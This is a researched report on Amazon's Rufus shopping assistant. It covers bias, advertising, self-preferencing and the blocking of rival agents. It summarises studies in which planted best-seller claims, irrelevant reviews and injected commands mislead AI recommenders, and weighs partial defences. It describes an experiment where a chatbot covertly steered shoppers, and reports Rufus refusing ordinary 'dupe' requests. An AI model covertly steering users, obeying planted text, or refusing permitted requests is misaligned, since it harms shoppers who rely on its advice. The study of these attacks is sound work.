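Across 113,472 trials with seven models, the effects varied widely. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, claiming that the headphones were a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair, while simply calling them popular was worth 0.7%. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth 1.8%.

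A best-seller claim may be useful information, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to give it some weight. A better test of wording alone described the same fact in two ways. When one product's description said that nine in ten buyers kept it and the other's said that one in ten returned it, GPT-4o preferred the first product until it cost 22.3% more.

Amazon's Nova Micro continued to choose headphones with the best-seller claim at more than double the price, largely because price had little effect on its choices. When two products were identical except for price and neither had a claim, it chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials. Rufus uses Claude Sonnet and Nova models, but Amazon has not said which versions, or how much they influence which products appear. These results are a reason to test Rufus, but they do not show how Rufus itself behaves.

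Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, gave models shopping requests where only one product met every requirement and each alternative missed one. When the researchers added a claim of high sales to one of the weaker products, accuracy fell by at least 18.5 percentage points for all four leading models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.5% to 62.5%. Planted commands to choose the weaker product had less consistent effects. They cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 46 points, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with them than without.

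Even irrelevant reviews can affect which product a model chooses. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five openly downloadable models to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, in 24 shopping tasks. They then added reviews about things outside those requirements, such as packaging. In their main comparison, adding praise for the wrong product and criticism of the right one more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice.

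Whether a review was favourable made little difference. Praise for the wrong product raised its chance of being chosen by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. Most of the advantage seems to have come from being mentioned at all. If Rufus behaved the same way, a seller could gain from reviews that a human reader would take as a warning.

These experiments probably exaggerate what a seller could achieve on Amazon. The researchers gave the model the text directly, along with a few products to choose from, whereas Rufus has to find both the products and the reviews among millions. But Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier work in which specially written web pages made live search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit competitors, so the effect also occurs outside invented shops.

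The effect also depends on how close the options are. In a similar test by Tang and colleagues that used job candidates, GPT-4o was easily misled when the best candidate led on only one of three criteria. When the best candidate led on two, the model's accuracy stayed at 98% or higher whatever the researchers added. Close choices are common on Amazon. Marketplace Pulse gives the example of garlic presses, for which the store has thousands of near-identical results. In such cases, a small influence could easily decide which product Rufus names.

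### Partial defences

A warning in the system prompt helps somewhat. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-4o to watch for bias and put quality first, the popularity claims reduced its accuracy by 8.5 points instead of 19.5. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon tried a defence that detects planted text and removes it before the model acts. Attacks that tried to change the goal of a task then succeeded only 2.4% of the time, compared with 9.5% for attacks on the information the model observed and 12.1% for attacks on its record of the task's current state.

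Limiting which tools a model can use did much less to stop attacks. They succeeded 15.4% of the time with that defence and 17.0% with none, because most of them changed the values the model was working with while it kept using the expected tools. A false claim in a product listing would work in much the same way, since Rufus is supposed to read listings. The reviews that Zheng and colleagues used would be even harder to filter out, because they contained no commands and had nothing wrong with them as reviews.

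## Advertising, Amazon's own products and the question of bias

Amazon can influence Rufus directly because it writes the system prompt, chooses the models and controls which products they can find, whereas a seller has to get text past Amazon's checks and hope the system retrieves it. Amazon also earns more from some sales than from others. It has its own brands, and its advertising business took in $17.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Smith, 2025, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*).

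Critics raised the issue when Rufus launched. *Concerns Over Bias in Amazon's AI Shopping Assistant Rufus*, an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, classes the case as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible, rather than an incident, meaning that harm has occurred. The entry is weak evidence because an AI system generated its text, the OECD warns readers not to treat it as an official view, and the entry mentions worried "regulators" without naming any.

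People use "bias" here to mean four things. A labelled sponsored placement is a paid position that shoppers can recognise as an ad. An unlabelled paid placement looks like an ordinary recommendation. Self-preferencing means that a platform ranks its own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit. Omission means leaving out products that would suit the shopper, such as a cheaper lookalike or something Amazon doesn't sell. Amazon openly sells placements in Rufus, and reporters have seen Rufus refuse requests for lookalikes. Unlabelled paid recommendations are so far only a fear, and the evidence of self-preferencing comes mostly from Amazon's other systems.

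### Why one answer can't reveal bias

A made-up formula shows how little it takes to change a recommendation. This is an illustration, not Amazon's formula:

Score = relevance + 0.02 × revenue

Relevance runs from 0 to 1, and revenue is what the shop earns from the sale, in dollars. Product A has a relevance of 0.90 and earns the shop $1, so it scores 0.92. Product B has a relevance of 0.85 and earns $4, so it scores 0.93 and ranks higher, although A suits the shopper better. If B's extra revenue is an advertising fee, B's position is a sponsored placement, whether or not it is labelled. If B is the shop's own product, ranking it above A is self-preferencing.

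The shopper sees only that the shop recommends B, a good product. A shop that ignored revenue and judged B more relevant would give the same answer. Since late 2024, Rufus has answered many broad questions by naming five products. In a list that short, a small bonus for one product can push another from fifth place to sixth, where the shopper never sees it.

Repeating a question doesn't show whether Rufus's answer is biased, because the answer can change with the shopper's history or the model that handles the question. An auditor would need many questions, an independent measure of relevance and some idea of what Amazon earns from each product. Outsiders rarely know the earnings, but they can usually tell which products are Amazon's own, so self-preferencing is easier to study than other commercial influences on a ranking.

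### Advertising in the assistant

Amazon began testing ads in Rufus in September 2024. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*, Amazon told advertisers that "Rufus may generate accompanying text based on the context of the conversation." Amazon declined to show the trade magazine Adweek what the ads would look like, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon quietly brings ads to its genAI search engine Rufus*.

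Amazon's search results have long included sponsored products, which shoppers can learn to skip. In Rufus, the system that gives the advice may also write the text that accompanies an ad. That text matters more than the ads themselves, because even if the product is labeled, the shopper may not know whether the sentence recommending it is part of the ad.

Sponsored ads now appear inside conversations with Alexa for Shopping, and existing campaigns are automatically eligible, according to Amazon Ads. Amazon also sells "prompts", which appear in search results and on product pages and invite shoppers to learn more about a product. Clicking one may open a conversation in Rufus or bring up a reply on the same page, according to Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026). Amazon offered prompts free from November 2025, and on 25 March 2026 it began charging US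 advertisers for each click.

Amazon's software, rather than the advertiser, writes these prompts, using the product page, the brand's own pages on Amazon, campaign data and other information. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that Amazon enrols advertisers automatically and lists a prompt in their accounts only after somebody has clicked it, so an advertiser may pay for a click on wording it has never seen. Shoppers get what Amazon calls a "virtual product expert", which draws largely on the seller's own marketing.

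Amazon Ads reports that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt go on talking about that brand. It is unclear whether the ad affects the rest of the conversation, for instance if the shopper then asks for alternatives. The March and June 2026 announcements don't describe what label, if any, shoppers see. Amazon openly calls the placements sponsored when it addresses advertisers, but that doesn't show that shoppers can always recognise them.

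Advertising in Rufus started small. Early tests suggested that it took about 1% of advertisers' search budgets, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon uses its customer base and ecosystem*, which also reported tests of video ads. Smith cites a Business Insider report that Amazon's internal projections were for over $700 million in indirect operating profit from Rufus in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027, including revenue from ads in Rufus's answers. Amazon has since introduced an ad format for Alexa+ that, according to Amazon Ads, lets customers go from ad to purchase without leaving the conversation.

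Amazon argues that ads help shoppers. In a statement on a lawsuit over its ad auctions, Amazon (2026) said that its early search results favoured products with many reviews and purchases, which hid newer and sometimes better ones. People searching for phone cables saw established best-sellers, and ads introduced them to portable chargers. This is a reasonable point, since a ranking without ads can also be unfair. Amazon also said that about 92% of the ads it places do not go to the highest bidder, because it considers relevance. But that figure only compares ads with other ads, so it doesn't show how often an ad takes the place of a better product whose seller didn't pay.

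### The word "dupe" and other omissions

A "dupe" is a cheaper product that resembles a fashionable one. For Business Insider's *Amazon's AI chatbot will help you shop* (2024), a reporter asked Rufus for dupes of Ugg boots, Adidas Samba trainers and Drunk Elephant skincare. Each time it immediately replied, "Sorry, I can't help with that." When the reporter asked for something similar to a brand-name product, without using the word "dupe", Rufus suggested leggings from CRZ Yoga that closely resembled Lululemon's.

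The instant, identical refusals suggest a filter on the word "dupe" rather than a policy of hiding cheaper products. Amazon bans counterfeits and doesn't let sellers use "dupe" in product names or descriptions, so Rufus may be applying a rule meant for listings. Amazon's spokesperson couldn't confirm that the word was forbidden and said that Rufus and search "may provide different experiences" while the company was testing.

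The test is weak evidence of commercial bias. The CRZ leggings had more than 10,000 reviews on Amazon, and refusing to help people find such products could easily cost the company sales. The refusal still hurt shoppers who used the ordinary word for what they wanted and didn't think to rephrase.

Amazon would benefit more obviously from leaving out other shops. Smith describes Rufus as a way to keep customers from researching products on Google or ChatGPT, where they might find other retailers. Amazon Ads now promotes the assistant for shopping on Amazon "and other stores from across the web", so the assistant no longer ignores other shops entirely. In its announcements to advertisers, Amazon has given no figures for how often the assistant sends customers to cheaper offers elsewhere.

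### Amazon's own products

Business Insider also reportedly asked Rufus for recommendations on Prime Day, and every product it picked was Amazon's own. That could be self-preferencing, or it could reflect Amazon's heavy discounts on its own devices for the event, since an unbiased list of the biggest discounts might be full of Echo speakers and Fire tablets. A better test would be to ask the same question on an ordinary day, or to ask about a category where rival products had equal discounts.

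The evidence about Amazon's search is stronger. The economist Joel Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-Preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, found that Amazon's own brands ranked 24 positions higher on average than products with similar observable characteristics. Their advantage fell from about 30 positions to about 20 around the time the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Act, which bans self-preferencing. The rankings of other major brands did not change in the same way. Merits that Waldfogel couldn't observe might explain why Amazon's products ranked higher, but those merits are unlikely to have shrunk just as the law changed.

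In *Alexa, in you, I trust!*, Dash and colleagues (2022) put 1,000 shopping queries to Amazon's voice assistant, which by default adds a single product to the customer's cart and may describe it as "a top result". In nearly 68% of cases, Amazon's desktop search ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice. The researchers then surveyed people about 30 queries where Alexa's choice differed from the top desktop result, and respondents preferred the desktop result in nearly 73% of cases.

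The audit shows that Alexa and Amazon's search could pick different products as the best, and that customers using Alexa saw only its choice. It does not show that Alexa favoured Amazon's brands. Delivery times or availability could explain some of the differences.

Neither study tested Rufus, and both used data from before Rufus's 2026 merger with Alexa+. The search findings are more relevant because AWS lists Amazon's search results among Rufus's sources. If those results favour Amazon's brands, Rufus could too, even if nobody designed it to.

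### Can a chatbot steer buyers unnoticed?

Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, tested whether a chatbot's operator could deliberately steer shoppers. Participants chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the assistant to ask about people's preferences and subtly push one product without lying. It pushed the first product to some participants and the second to others.

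About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had pushed the other way. They also rated the product the assistant favoured 19% more attractive. When asked, 39% said they had not noticed the assistant trying to influence them. The effect was stronger in this group but still significant among those who had noticed, so warning shoppers might not protect them.

The 36% is the difference between pushing participants one way and pushing them the other. If the two pushes were equally strong, each would have moved about 18% of participants compared with a neutral assistant. The purchases were also hypothetical, and people may resist more when they are spending their own money. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and a company with a customer's purchase history could tailor its arguments far better than this assistant did.

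The experiment shows that an operator could steer shoppers with just a few lines in a system prompt. There is no evidence that Amazon has written such lines, and Tenable's Pepsi test was about steering by outsiders.

### Why the 60% figure doesn't show that Rufus causes purchases

Amazon says customers who use Rufus while shopping are 60% more likely to complete a purchase than those who don't. According to The Keyword, a marketing publication, the figure also appeared in a leaked presentation Amazon used to sell ads in Rufus.

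People choose whether to use Rufus, and those who do may already be more likely to buy. Somebody who asks whether a jacket is machine washable is probably already thinking of buying it, while somebody idly scrolling has no reason to ask. Suppose serious shoppers buy something on 20% of visits and casual browsers on 5%, whether or not they use Rufus. If 52% of Rufus users are serious shoppers but only 20% of other customers are, Rufus users will buy on 12.8% of visits and the others on 8%, which makes Rufus users 60% more likely to buy.

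Amazon could measure Rufus's effect on sales by hiding it from a random selection of customers and comparing their purchases with everyone else's. Andy Jassy's claim in October 2025 that Rufus would bring in over $10 billion a year in "incremental" sales implies some estimate of what people would have bought without it. Smith reports that the estimate counts purchases up to seven days after a conversation, but a longer window doesn't show that Rufus caused those purchases, since a serious shopper may well buy within the week anyway.

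The same objection applies to a newer figure. *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Jassy said in October 2026 that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order. People may be more likely to ask for advice about a television than about batteries, which could explain the larger orders. If Rufus does persuade people to spend more, that is good for Amazon, but it is not evidence that they bought the right things.

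### Blocking Meta's shopping agent

Shoppers who distrust Amazon's assistant could in principle use another company's. Meta released Muse, an AI agent that can shop for a user, in early September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, and MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Meta refused. Amazon blocked Muse from its store later that month, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It also said that Muse's access would violate the conditions of use its customers had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

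Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded that "not everyone wants to be an early adopter" and that Meta would work with companies on terms that suited them. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify had already signed up. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse by late October, and that over a quarter of its users shopped with it, spending more than $200 per purchase on average.

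Amazon's security concerns are credible, because an agent that reads reviews and can also spend money is an obvious target for indirect prompt injection. But Amazon also has a commercial reason to block agents like Muse, which, as Herrera notes, bypass the ads people see when they visit the store themselves. Jassy told analysts that outside agents were not to blame for one quarter's disappointing ad growth, which Constantin puts at 11%. He argued that few customers shop through them because the experience is still poor, which may be true, though customers can't judge an agent that Amazon blocks.

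The block also followed a legal setback. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a browser whose agent could shop on Amazon.com, and won a preliminary injunction. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, explain that an appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026 because Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal and Californian computer-access laws it had relied on. The decision limits one legal route to keeping agents out, but Amazon could still use technical measures, as it did against Muse.

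This dispute makes any bias in Rufus's answers harder to avoid, because a shopper can't send Muse into Amazon's store to check whether a better or cheaper product was missing from the list. It doesn't show that the answers are biased.

### The cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, before Rufus launched. The FTC alleges that Amazon replaced relevant search results with paid ads, deliberately increased the number of "junk ads", and favoured its own products over ones it knew were better. A judge let the federal case proceed in 2024 but dismissed some of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024).

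The trial was due to start in October 2026, but the judge moved it to 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether delays in a California case should push the FTC trial back further. Both sides filed pretrial papers on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December, according to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*.

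Much of the current argument is about Amazon's pricing rules, which allegedly punish sellers for charging less on other sites. The FTC and the states put the cost to consumers at more than $11 billion a year, while Amazon says the rules protect customers' trust. Rhodes writes that it is unclear whether the trial will reach Amazon's wider marketplace practices. Even a ruling on search bias would concern the store's search results, not the chatbot, although it could reveal internal evidence about how Amazon ranks its own products.

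On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed a separate suit over advertising. Amazon had told advertisers it ran second-price auctions, in which the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder. The FTC alleges that since 2019 Amazon has added hidden surcharges, so that by 2024 advertisers paid their full bid about 80% of the time. In November, Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reported new details of the alleged price increases. Amazon denies misleading anyone and says no advertiser pays more than its bid.

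This case is about what advertisers pay, so Amazon could lose it even if it never misled shoppers about which products are ads. The case may still affect the assistant, because the price of a click on a prompt depends on the same auctions, according to PPC Land.

The rules for a chatbot that steers its users are less settled. Werner and colleagues found in 2024 that it was unclear how US law on deceptive advertising and the EU's Digital Services Act applied to shopping assistants. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but in their reading it exempts advertising. They recommended guidance like the FTC's 2002 letter on how search engines should mark paid results. They also called for independent audits, which are harder for a chatbot than for a fixed ranking because the same question can produce different answers.
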